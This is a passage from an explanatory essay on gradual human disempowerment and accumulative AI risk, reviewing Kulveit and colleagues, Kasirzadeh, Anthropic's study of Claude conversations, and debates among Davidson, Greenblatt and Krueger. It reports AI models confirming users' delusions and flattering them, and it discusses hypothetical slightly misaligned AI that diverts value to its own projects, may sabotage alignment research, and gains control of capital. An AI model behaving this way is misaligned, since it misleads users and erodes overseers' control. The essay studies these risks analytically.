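| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians rely on AI to write and interpret the law | The government treats people as a security risk, and they can neither understand its laws nor resist |

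Kulveit and colleagues give the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. The comparison is more useful for picturing the outcome than for explaining how it might happen, since these peoples lost their power largely through conquest.

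People with relatively little power could live comfortably for a long time, but they could no longer protect that comfort. Their dividends would depend on property laws that AI systems interpreted and enforced. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who noted that English landowners lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position. If a data centre could pay more than a farm for the same land and electricity, both would tend to go to the data centre. Humans need a lot of land, energy and other resources to live, so this process could end in human extinction without anyone intending it.

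The step from relative to absolute disempowerment has less support than the rest of the argument. A very rich economy could keep everyone alive with a tiny share of its output. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that somebody must have both the power and the motive to set that share aside, and that people would have lost the power by then.

### How losses in one system spread to the others

Suppose a country's banks and insurers replace most of their staff with AI. Their profits rise because they pay less in wages. They spend some of the profit on advertising and media companies to spread the message that limits on AI threaten the country's prosperity. By then most people get their news through AI assistants, and many are fond of an AI companion, so they accept the message easily. Voters elect a government that promises lighter rules. The government already relies on taxes from automated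 companies, so it has its own reason to keep the promise. More companies then automate, which provides more money for the next campaign.

Parts of this loop are familiar. Tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies with large investments in advanced AI already own most of the biggest social media sites, according to Kulveit and colleagues. But businesses also lose many political fights, and the loop speeds up only if each round leaves them with more influence than the last. Kulveit and colleagues show that this could happen but don't estimate how strong the effect would be.

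Using a healthy system to correct a failing one can leave people dependent on the healthy one. The government in this example could tax the banks and pay every citizen an income, which would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But citizens would then depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on them for taxes, so economic power would shift from citizens to the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the outcome would then depend on the government continuing to act in its citizens' interests.

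The same difficulty arises with culture. A government could restrict manipulative AI companions and propaganda, but officials would then have more control over what citizens see and say. Giving voters more direct power over the government could guard against that, but a campaign that swayed voters would then have more effect on the law. A policy can therefore look successful in one system while making people less secure overall. Such measures need not fail, however. A basic income would still be better than poverty, and it might give people more time to respond.

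### Why well-behaved AI might not be enough

Every AI system in the banking example could do exactly what its user wanted. The hiring system finds the cheapest way to get the work done, the marketing system writes a persuasive but truthful campaign, and the ministry's system accurately forecasts tax income. None of them has a hidden goal. People still lose influence, because competition shapes what each user asks for. A bank manager who told the hiring system to protect jobs would soon make the bank less profitable and might be fired.

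This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. They worry about the combined effect of millions of instructions that each make sense to the person giving them. Some critics reply that aligned AI could warn people about the trend and help them agree to stop it.

If those who expect a gradual loss of control are right, preventing an abrupt takeover could even speed up that loss. People hesitate to hand important decisions to systems they distrust. Once developers could show that their systems were honest and obedient, companies and ministries would have fewer reasons to keep a person in charge.

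### Why planning would have to start early

The strongest reason to plan now for a gradual loss of human influence is that people would lose their means of resisting it as their influence declined. Workers today can win a dispute by refusing to work, and citizens can put pressure on a government that needs their taxes and cooperation. If people did only a twentieth of the work in an economy, a general strike would barely disrupt it. If a society waited until the harm was obvious, its usual ways of forcing change might no longer work.

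The argument also relies on fewer assumptions about how AI works internally than the case for an abrupt takeover. Its main assumptions are about society: that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, that competition will push institutions to use it, and that people will lose influence once nobody needs their work. Historians and economists can study the last two, though they have no example of a society that could do without human labour.

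Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. They give no probability or date of their own. Critch's estimate is one person's judgement and far from a consensus, but if he is right, there is little time to prepare. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome, and they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The idea reached a wide audience only recently. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (October 2026) presented it as new to its readers.

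### Delegation in conversations with Claude

Researchers have begun to measure how much people delegate decisions to AI and depend on it. These studies can show whether some of the habits that the argument predicts have started to form. They do not show a civilisation losing control, which would mean that people could no longer change what their institutions did.

The largest such study, Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study concerns individuals rather than institutions. It counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their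 values. Losing a skill does not count by itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is just as able to act on accurate beliefs.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a validation set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

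Severe cases were rare. The most common kind had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have around 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

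The researchers also looked for signs of resulting harm, and found users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taking actions that did not reflect their values in 0.018%. Some users had asked for complete romantic messages, sent them, and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

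Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. That trend comes only from conversations on which users chose to send feedback, so a change in who sent feedback could explain it. The ratings are more informative for the gradual argument. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did the average conversation. A developer that trained its models to win approval could therefore encourage dependence without meaning to, and a more cautious competitor might lose customers.

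Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from the more permanent, structural loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, but they suggest how one might lead to the other. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. Those users could win by working faster, even if their output no longer reflects what they value. More and more important work would then reflect values that nobody had chosen. The study does not test this idea, and could not have done so with only a week of private chats.

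### Delegation at work

Some workers are moving from doing tasks to supervising them. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) report on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing, based on interviews with managers, technical leaders and workers about their early use of generative AI. In some cases, customer service staff had stopped talking to customers and instead oversaw a chatbot that did. Armstrong and Shah compare this with earlier automation such as aircraft autopilots and computer-controlled machine tools, which also turned operators into supervisors.

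One common use of AI comes closer to replacing human judgement. Many projects require employees to consult experts in several fields, and companies have tried using AI to predict, from those experts' past work, what they would say. The employee still makes the decision, but may no longer ask a colleague who once had a say in it. A company might do this to save a few hours, without intending to reduce anyone's influence.

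Other findings fit the gradual argument less well. Companies differed widely in how they used AI, and employees often had considerable freedom to decide how to use it. The most mature projects often needed support and advice from experts close to the work. Some tools reduced the expertise a task required, while others demanded as much as before or more. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers can still choose how AI changes jobs. Competition had evidently not forced all these companies to use AI in the same way. But the study covers an early period of experiments, when companies gave up little by keeping people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive pressure to grow as AI improves.

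Supervision also preserves human control only if the supervisors pay attention and understand the work. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discusses the MIT study alongside a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop checking them carefully, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills supervisors need. A company could then have a human approve every decision while exercising very little judgement. The MIT study did not measure how often this happens.

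### The labour share

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, so it seems a natural measure of how much an economy depends on people. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7% for US businesses outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). At the end of 1960 it was 66.2% (chart in Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). A related measure, which compares workers' compensation with all the income earned in the US economy, dropped to 49.6% for July to September 2026, according to *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) in the Main Street Independent.

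These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the US labour share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Their dataset covers the whole economy, so the levels are not directly comparable, but the business series has fallen too far to be called stable. This does not undermine their main argument, which is about what would happen if the share fell towards zero. However, the decline suggests that the labour share is an imprecise measure of human influence, since Americans did not lose a fifth of their control over the country between 1960 and 2026.

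AI probably explains little of the decline so far. GDN Online attributes the long fall to weaker unions and the movement of manufacturing abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently. Economists at the New York Fed (2026) found that the drop since the Covid pandemic had followed the business cycle in a similar way to earlier drops.

The pace is also far too slow for the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Between 1960 and 2026 the share fell by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would take more than 250 years to reach zero. A loss of influence within a decade or two would require a sharp break from the trend. A clear sign of such a break would be businesses producing much more with far fewer people. Output per hour grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but people working in American businesses still worked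 0.2% more hours in total than a year earlier.

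## The view that slow damage ends in a sudden collapse

A slow process could also end in the collapse of society, a more violent outcome than Kulveit and colleagues expect. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced this idea of accumulative AI risk in a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*.

Researchers tend to distinguish existential risks from social ones such as disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs, and usually debate the two separately. In a 2023 interview, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh, who wanted to connect the two debates, argues that social harms can become existential if enough of them build up and interact.

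### Decisive and accumulative risk

The decisive hypothesis, as Kasirzadeh calls it, is that the existential risk from superintelligent AI lies in "abrupt large-scale events" that cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. An abrupt takeover is the standard example. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience here has roughly the same meaning as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where it is the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

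The decisive and accumulative hypotheses differ in the source of the disruption, how it spreads and how the catastrophe unfolds. The source is a single superintelligent system in the decisive hypothesis, while the accumulative hypothesis involves many sources, including ordinary AI systems that each do limited harm. These systems may be unrelated, such as a trading program, a surveillance network and a tool for faking videos.

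A superintelligence could disrupt almost every part of society, since it could use factories, power grids and financial markets to pursue its goal. Ordinary AI systems affect particular parts of society, and the harm spreads through the connections between those parts. For example, fake videos might influence an election, and the new government might start a trade war that damages an already unstable economy.

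In the decisive case, the catastrophe also speeds up unchecked, because each gain in computing power makes the next one easier. In the accumulative case, society repairs some of the damage for a time and may even seem to recover, but each disruption reduces its capacity for repair.

Earlier research on other global risks also emphasised weakness rather than the event that triggers the collapse. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) distinguish a hazard from society's vulnerability and exposure to it, and suggest that vulnerability and exposure may matter most when a complex system such as civilisation collapses.

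### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants help to run homes, businesses and cities, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Five kinds of harm have been building up:

- AI-made propaganda, tailored to each person, has made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can no longer tell real messages and documents from fakes.
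- Democracies and dictatorships alike use AI for mass surveillance, and citizens have lost trust in their institutions.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- Constant monitoring has eroded privacy and free expression, and AI profiling treats some groups unfairly.

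Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Kasirzadeh does not say who launches it. The blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people, and financial markets, already destabilised by AI, collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people so divided and distrustful that officials struggle to restore order. AI errors that once seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

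The earlier harms matter because they remove ways of coping with the attack. In a healthier world, people might believe emergency broadcasts, and governments might send one another engineers and spare transformers. By 2040 in the story, much of that trust and cooperation has been lost.

The trigger makes the story less convincing as an illustration, however. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that even a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened society. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster even for a strong society, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the attack and how much from the earlier decline. A regional power failure that led to the same collapse would have been a clearer example. The story also leaves out most of the resistance that such harms would provoke, as Jedlička objects.

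### Why gradual disempowerment is different

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger or collapse, because banks, courts and power stations could all keep working. In Kasirzadeh's story, they stop working. Her 2040 also looks troubled rather than prosperous, with mass unemployment and unstable markets.

A remedy for one problem could therefore worsen the other. If an AI system ran a national power grid so well that blackouts almost disappeared, the country would be less likely to suffer a collapse like the one in 2040, but its citizens would depend more heavily on a system that few of them understood. Keeping trained human operators who could run the grid by hand would help with both problems, but an electricity company facing competition might not want to pay for them.

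Researchers do not always distinguish the two ideas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative loss of control" as a weakening of resilience that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It then models this risk on gradual disempowerment, with AI displacing workers until people cannot afford to survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "decisive" for collapses in which a clear triggering event pushes connected systems past a threshold, and "accumulative" for gradual disempowerment. Under these definitions, Kasirzadeh's story would be a decisive risk. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use "accumulative" more broadly, for harm that develops through repeated use of AI, whether or not it contributes to a later catastrophe.

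### How small losses of safety add up

A slow decline can produce a sudden disaster if it uses up a safety margin that nobody is watching. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives the example of banks. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so regulators saw no failures that would have led them to tighten the rules. The system could withstand shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point, after which trouble could spread from bank to bank.

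A small calculation shows how quickly the danger can grow. It is the present author's own illustration and does not come from Kasirzadeh or Vredenburgh. Let *m* stand for society's safety margin, and suppose that the chance of a shock exceeding that margin in any given year is

yearly chance = e^(−m)

where e is about 2.718.

| Safety margin *m* | Yearly chance of a shock that exceeds it | Average wait for one |
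|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | about 150 years |
| 4 | 1.8% | about 55 years |
| 3 | 5.0% | about 20 years |
| 2 | 13.5% | about 7 years |

When the margin falls from 5 to 2, an overwhelming shock becomes twenty times as likely. Thirty changes that each reduce the margin by 0.1 could produce that fall. The first would raise the yearly chance of such a shock from 0.67% to 0.74%, so an official who reviewed it alone would have little reason to object. Vredenburgh sees the same difficulty with the precautionary principle, the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. The rule might allow every new AI system when applied to one at a time, but recommend caution when applied to all of them together.

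A society could also go ten years without an overwhelming shock by luck. If three of the thirty changes happened each year, the chance of this would be about 60%. People might then conclude that the changes had been safe, even though the yearly chance of such a shock had by then reached 13.5%.

These results depend heavily on the formula, which assumes that very large shocks are very rare. If the yearly chance of an overwhelming shock were proportional to 1/*m* instead, the same fall in the margin would make one only two and a half times as likely. Nobody has measured *m* for a real society, and people can rebuild a safety margin as well as use it up.

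*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models in more mathematical detail how AI could wear down the ability to adapt. In this model, AI assistance replaces some of the exploration that maintains that ability. If the ability falls below a minimum level, it keeps declining towards zero. Good results today are a poor guide to how well people would cope with a sudden change, because AI can keep performance high while the ability shrinks.

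### Is the model too complex to use?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how society works, and the paperclip story leaves most of it out. Researchers could monitor several kinds of harm together, look for early signs of instability and refine the hypothesis with computer simulations.

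But a realistic model can still be useless for prediction if nobody knows what values to use. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), a mathematical study of how societies collapse, found that the outcome depended strongly on the chosen values even in a very simple model. It warns against highly complicated models with hundreds of poorly controlled values. Kasirzadeh has not yet simulated the 2040 story and leaves open where the dangerous thresholds lie.

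The idea may have a more modest use, similar to that of stress tests in banking. Since the financial crisis of 2008, central banks have used these tests to estimate whether banks could survive a specified shock, without predicting when one will come. Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop ways of measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI. An electricity company, for instance, could test whether its staff can restart the grid without AI tools.

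Public trust would be much harder to test, because nobody can count it the way a regulator counts a bank's capital. The cause of a change is also hard to establish. Li and colleagues point out that someone who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant might be isolated because of the assistant, or might be using it because they are isolated. The objection is therefore strong against using Kasirzadeh's model to forecast a collapse, but weaker against using it to find weak points. Even that work has barely begun, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience to AI harms as uneven and largely untested.

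### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. The historian Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity, according to Roman's *Theories and Models*. A society could later rebuild after such a loss, so Toby Ord counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is unrecoverable, according to the EA Forum's *civilizational collapse*.

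Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites the Covid-19 pandemic, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a disaster can spread around the world but poor evidence that the damage would last, since world output fell in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following year.

Others have made a stronger case that a modern collapse would be worse than earlier ones. Penguin's description of Luke Kemp's history of societal collapse, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), says that a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible". The book's US publisher, Penguin Random House, says only that it is likely to be "long-lasting and more dire than ever before". Only the first of these claims describes an existential catastrophe. In an interview, *'Self-termination is most likely'*,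 Kemp says that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome, but that rulers fighting to keep power today would have nuclear weapons. People in earlier societies could also return to farming or foraging much more easily than most people can now.

Populations have often recovered from past declines, but slowly. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, reviewed research on population declines over the past 30,000 years and found that most took 100 to 500 years to reverse. Jehn roughly estimates that a return from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years in good conditions. Survivors who still had agriculture, books and tools would start from a much better position.

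The last step, from farming to industry, is the most doubtful. Jehn notes that industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and that people have since used up much of the easily reached coal. Survivors could melt down metal from the ruins, but they might lack cheap fuel. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, partly by using technology that richer countries had developed. If every industrial country collapsed, nobody could catch up in that way. This supports Kasirzadeh's point about global connection better than the pandemic does, although it remains uncertain whether the collapse would be permanent.

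A collapsed system can also be harder to restore than it was to maintain. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, describes how conditions may have to improve well past the original tipping point before a system recovers. For example, customers who have fled a failing bank may not return until its finances are better than they were just before the panic. This could delay recovery for a long time without making it impossible.

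Permanence therefore needs evidence of its own, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue. For a risk that passes through a catastrophe, they multiply two probabilities:

chance of a permanent loss = chance of the catastrophe × chance of not recovering from it

If the yearly chance of collapse were 13.5%, as in the illustration above, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe would be about 0.14% if one collapse in a hundred proved permanent, and nearly 7% if half did. Kasirzadeh's story mainly concerns the chance of collapse and gives little information about the chance of recovery.

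The accumulative view has particular difficulty explaining why people could not recover, because after the collapse there may be no one trying to stop them from rebuilding. A hostile AI could do so after an abrupt takeover, and powerful institutions could keep people from regaining control after gradual disempowerment. But a worldwide collapse might disable the AI systems along with the power grids they depend on, so something else, such as exhausted resources, lost knowledge or too few survivors, would have to make the loss permanent.

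Larger wars and engineered pathogens both appear in the story and might kill enough people to prevent recovery. But Kasirzadeh does not describe the wars leading to that outcome, and the pathogens play no part in the collapse. Her story shows how accumulated harms could turn a serious attack into a global disaster, but not that the disaster would be permanent. She allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, which her scenario supports much better.

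## Would aligned AI or public resistance stop a gradual loss of control?

Unlike the survivors of a collapse, people who were gradually losing influence would still have working courts, markets and governments, and could ask very capable AI systems what was going wrong. Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore think that aligned AI would prevent the loss of control, or at least keep some humans in charge. Others expect institutions to adapt as AI spreads, or the public to rebel. If any of these critics is right, there is less reason to work on the gradual risk now.

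### Does the risk depend on misaligned AI?

The most detailed criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the story all depend on a more familiar danger. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will keep their wealth and can use AI to protect their interests, which concentrates power. If the systems don't, even the owners might lose control, but the cause is then misaligned AI. Davidson could imagine everyone losing power even if researchers solved alignment, but guessed this was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

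The guess followed a couple of days of reading and is not based on a model. Even if it is right, a tenth of a large risk can be worth preventing. Someone who gave power concentration a 10% chance would give the pure form of gradual disempowerment about 1%, which is high for an irreversible outcome. David Krueger, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the idea only had to be plausible enough to consider, and Davidson agreed to qualify the comparison. Krueger also thought that saying the risk relies on misalignment was not much of a concession, because he does not consider today's systems aligned.

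Jan Kulveit replied that much depends on what alignment means. He had in mind a system that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not "egregiously bad". He thinks everyone could still end up without power in a world full of such systems. He would agree with Davidson if alignment meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity would want after long reflection. But Davidson said he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, even if AI met only Kulveit's weaker definition. So they disagree about how society works as well as about how to define alignment.

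Davidson took the risk more seriously when he imagined slightly misaligned AI that never seeks power but isn't quite honest or loyal. In his best attempt at such a story, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for particular customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and justify what they are already doing, so companies gradually stop selling blunt ones. Many users come to think it is fine for an AI system to spend resources on its own projects. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that put over 99% of the value they create into things no human wants and pass on the rest.

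Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still did not rate it as a large risk, partly because slight misalignment might not last. Millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, could spend years on the problem as the economy changed. If they were reasonably honest, they would make progress, and each generation would help to align the next. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an AI takeover rather than a gradual loss of control. Davidson allowed that the systems might neither sabotage alignment research nor care whether it succeeds. METR's tests in November 2026 make that more plausible, because public models were weakest where success is hard to define, as it often is in alignment research.

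Whether gradual disempowerment is a separate risk matters less for planning than this dispute suggests. Davidson accepts that Kulveit and colleagues describe a new route to power concentration, in which markets and culture weaken everyone else and leave an elite in control without anyone plotting to seize power. Laws against coups and checks for secret loyalties in military AI would not block that route.

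### Who would own the capital?

The economic part of Davidson's objection is that people can have an income without wages. Suppose that human workers receive a fraction *L* of everything the economy produces, that the rest goes to the owners of capital, and that humans own a fraction *H* of the capital. Then

human share of income = L + (1 − L) × H

If humans own all the capital, *H* is 1 and they receive all the income whatever the labour share, even if machines do all the work. Since most people own little capital, the profits would then go to rather few people, which is why Davidson expects power concentration.

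For humans as a whole to lose out, AI systems would have to gain control of capital. Davidson sees no competitive reason for that, because an owner can let an AI system invest unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies would push their wages down towards the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. A commenter replied that some AI-run businesses would earn more than they cost to run, as successful companies do, and would reinvest the difference. Their growth might also be hard to tax, since an AI system could present its own consumption as a business expense. Davidson found the point about expenses interesting and agreed that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs.

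A small advantage could matter a great deal if it lasted. Take a hypothetical case in which AI systems control 1% of all capital at first. Their capital grows by 15.5% a year because they reinvest nearly everything, while human capital grows by 5% because its owners spend more of their returns. AI capital then gains on human capital by a factor of 1.155 / 1.05 = 1.10 each year, and after *t* years

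AI share of capital = 1.10^t / (1.10^t + 99)

| Years | AI share of capital | Human share of income if workers earn half of output | Human share of income if workers earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 30 | 15% | 93% | 85% |
| 60 | 75% | 62% | 25% |

In this example, a finance minister might see little to worry about for the first 30 years, but AI systems would hold half of all capital after about 48 years. People would not be poor, because their own capital would have grown almost nineteenfold by year 60. Their disempowerment would be relative rather than absolute. The pace depends heavily on the assumed advantage. If AI capital grew by a factor of 1.5 a year relative to people's capital, as it might in a very fast-growing economy, it would pass half in just over 11 years.

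People can also own something on paper without controlling it. Kulveit pointed out that investors and taxpayers both rely on the state to enforce the rules, so people who lived on dividends would depend on it more than workers do. Someone replying on his behalf added that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit's example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the money, but the modern king has almost no such power.

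Another commenter objected that the kings had not lost their power gradually. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war and James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew this. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest then surrendering. This is a fair objection to using kings as an example of smooth decline, although the monarchy does show that a title can long outlast its power.

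People may also be unable to buy the assets that matter. The reply on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since gone public. Defenders of Davidson's view answered that such limits would apply to AI systems at least as strictly as to people. If so, the limits favour the humans who already have access, which again leads to power concentration.

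### Would honest AI advisers be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that self-interest and honest AI advice would be enough to keep some humans in control. Before changing how their company was run, directors could ask an AI adviser whether they would lose their power as a result, and choose something else if the answer was yes. Shareholders and voters could do the same, and if a few organisations still escaped human control, everyone else could use the courts against them. Rivals would not need to cooperate, because each powerful person only has to protect their own position. The argument depends on single-single alignment, meaning that one AI system reliably serves one person.

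Greenblatt claims only that some humans would still decide what happened, not that most people would be fine. He thinks they could all lose their jobs, and he takes misaligned AI and human power grabs seriously.

Kulveit doubts that powerful people are as free as this argument assumes. A chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution they nominally lead, in return for status and money. Kulveit expects AI systems in such institutions to serve the institution too. He imagines a citizen asking an honest AI adviser whether society is heading for disempowerment. The adviser says yes, and that avoiding it would take massive reform of the government. But it cannot legally help with anything that might destabilise the state, so it offers mental health advice instead.

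Kulveit put a related dilemma to Davidson. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to the president, the country has moved towards personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people.

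Krueger argues that competition could cause humans to lose control even if AI is aligned. He described two teams, each made up of humans and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must remain in charge. Krueger predicts that the first team will win and that its humans will no longer be in control, even though every AI system did what it was told.

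Greenblatt replied that the second team could instead ask its AI to compete just as hard as the other team's, while leaving the humans to decide what to do with the winnings. Keeping those humans alive would cost very little, since feeding everyone on Earth takes only about 1% of world output. A commenter answered that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take closer to 100% of today's output, although the economy would be growing. The commenter also compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month, one on a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the rest, and the other on ten AI workers. The commenter argued that investors would prefer the second company even if all the AI was perfectly aligned.

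Greenblatt also worked through a case in which safety takes time. Two AI companies are racing, and the careful one starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If aligning its AI costs nothing, it wins half the time. Now suppose that it has to pause for a month to work on alignment, and that this work succeeds half the time. It must start more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six, so

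chance of winning with aligned AI = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Caution has cut the company's chances by two thirds. Greenblatt would call this a failure to align AI in time, rather than gradual disempowerment. He also thinks the trade-off would arise only once, whereas Krueger expects people to face such trade-offs repeatedly, because proving each new system safe will remain expensive.

In the ownership example, if AI capital gained on human capital by a factor of 1.10 a year for three years before humans caught up, its share would rise from 1% to about 1.3%. If the same advantage lasted 60 years, its share would reach 75%. So Greenblatt's case is strong if people only have to solve alignment once, and much weaker if they must keep devoting resources to it while less careful rivals do not.

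Honest advisers might also fail to stop an arms race that nobody wants. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* asked whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. AI diplomats might find a settlement that people had missed, but they might also use cleverer threats or make the weaker side fear that a complicated deal was a trap. Davidson said that one country's AI could not confirm that another country's AI would keep a promise without inspecting how that AI was trained, and the second country might refuse for fear of spying. Krueger added that there may be no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperating. Davidson still expects agreement to be fairly easy, because only a few countries and companies would lead in AI and they would deal with one another repeatedly.

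People also have to want the advice. Leaders already appoint bad advisers, a pattern the researcher Steven Byrnes calls "conservation of wisdom". Chatbot users can also favour bad advice. Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude found that users rated conversations with the potential to disempower them more favourably than average. A director with a fortune at stake would have a stronger reason to want the truth than someone asking about a relationship, so this evidence counts more against relying on advisers to protect the public than against Greenblatt's claim about the powerful.

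On balance, Davidson and Greenblatt have the stronger argument about the most extreme outcome, because nobody has yet described in concrete steps how heads of state and major shareholders with honest, loyal AI would all lose control. They have done much less to show that everyone else would keep any influence.

### Should people hand decisions to aligned AI?

Davidson also questioned whether losing direct control would be bad, since humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might do better on every count. He compared insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make the big choices, and thought refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He would want strong evidence that the AI was aligned before handing over control.

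This became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view often argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. They apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters.

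Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, based on values that might derive from human ones. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

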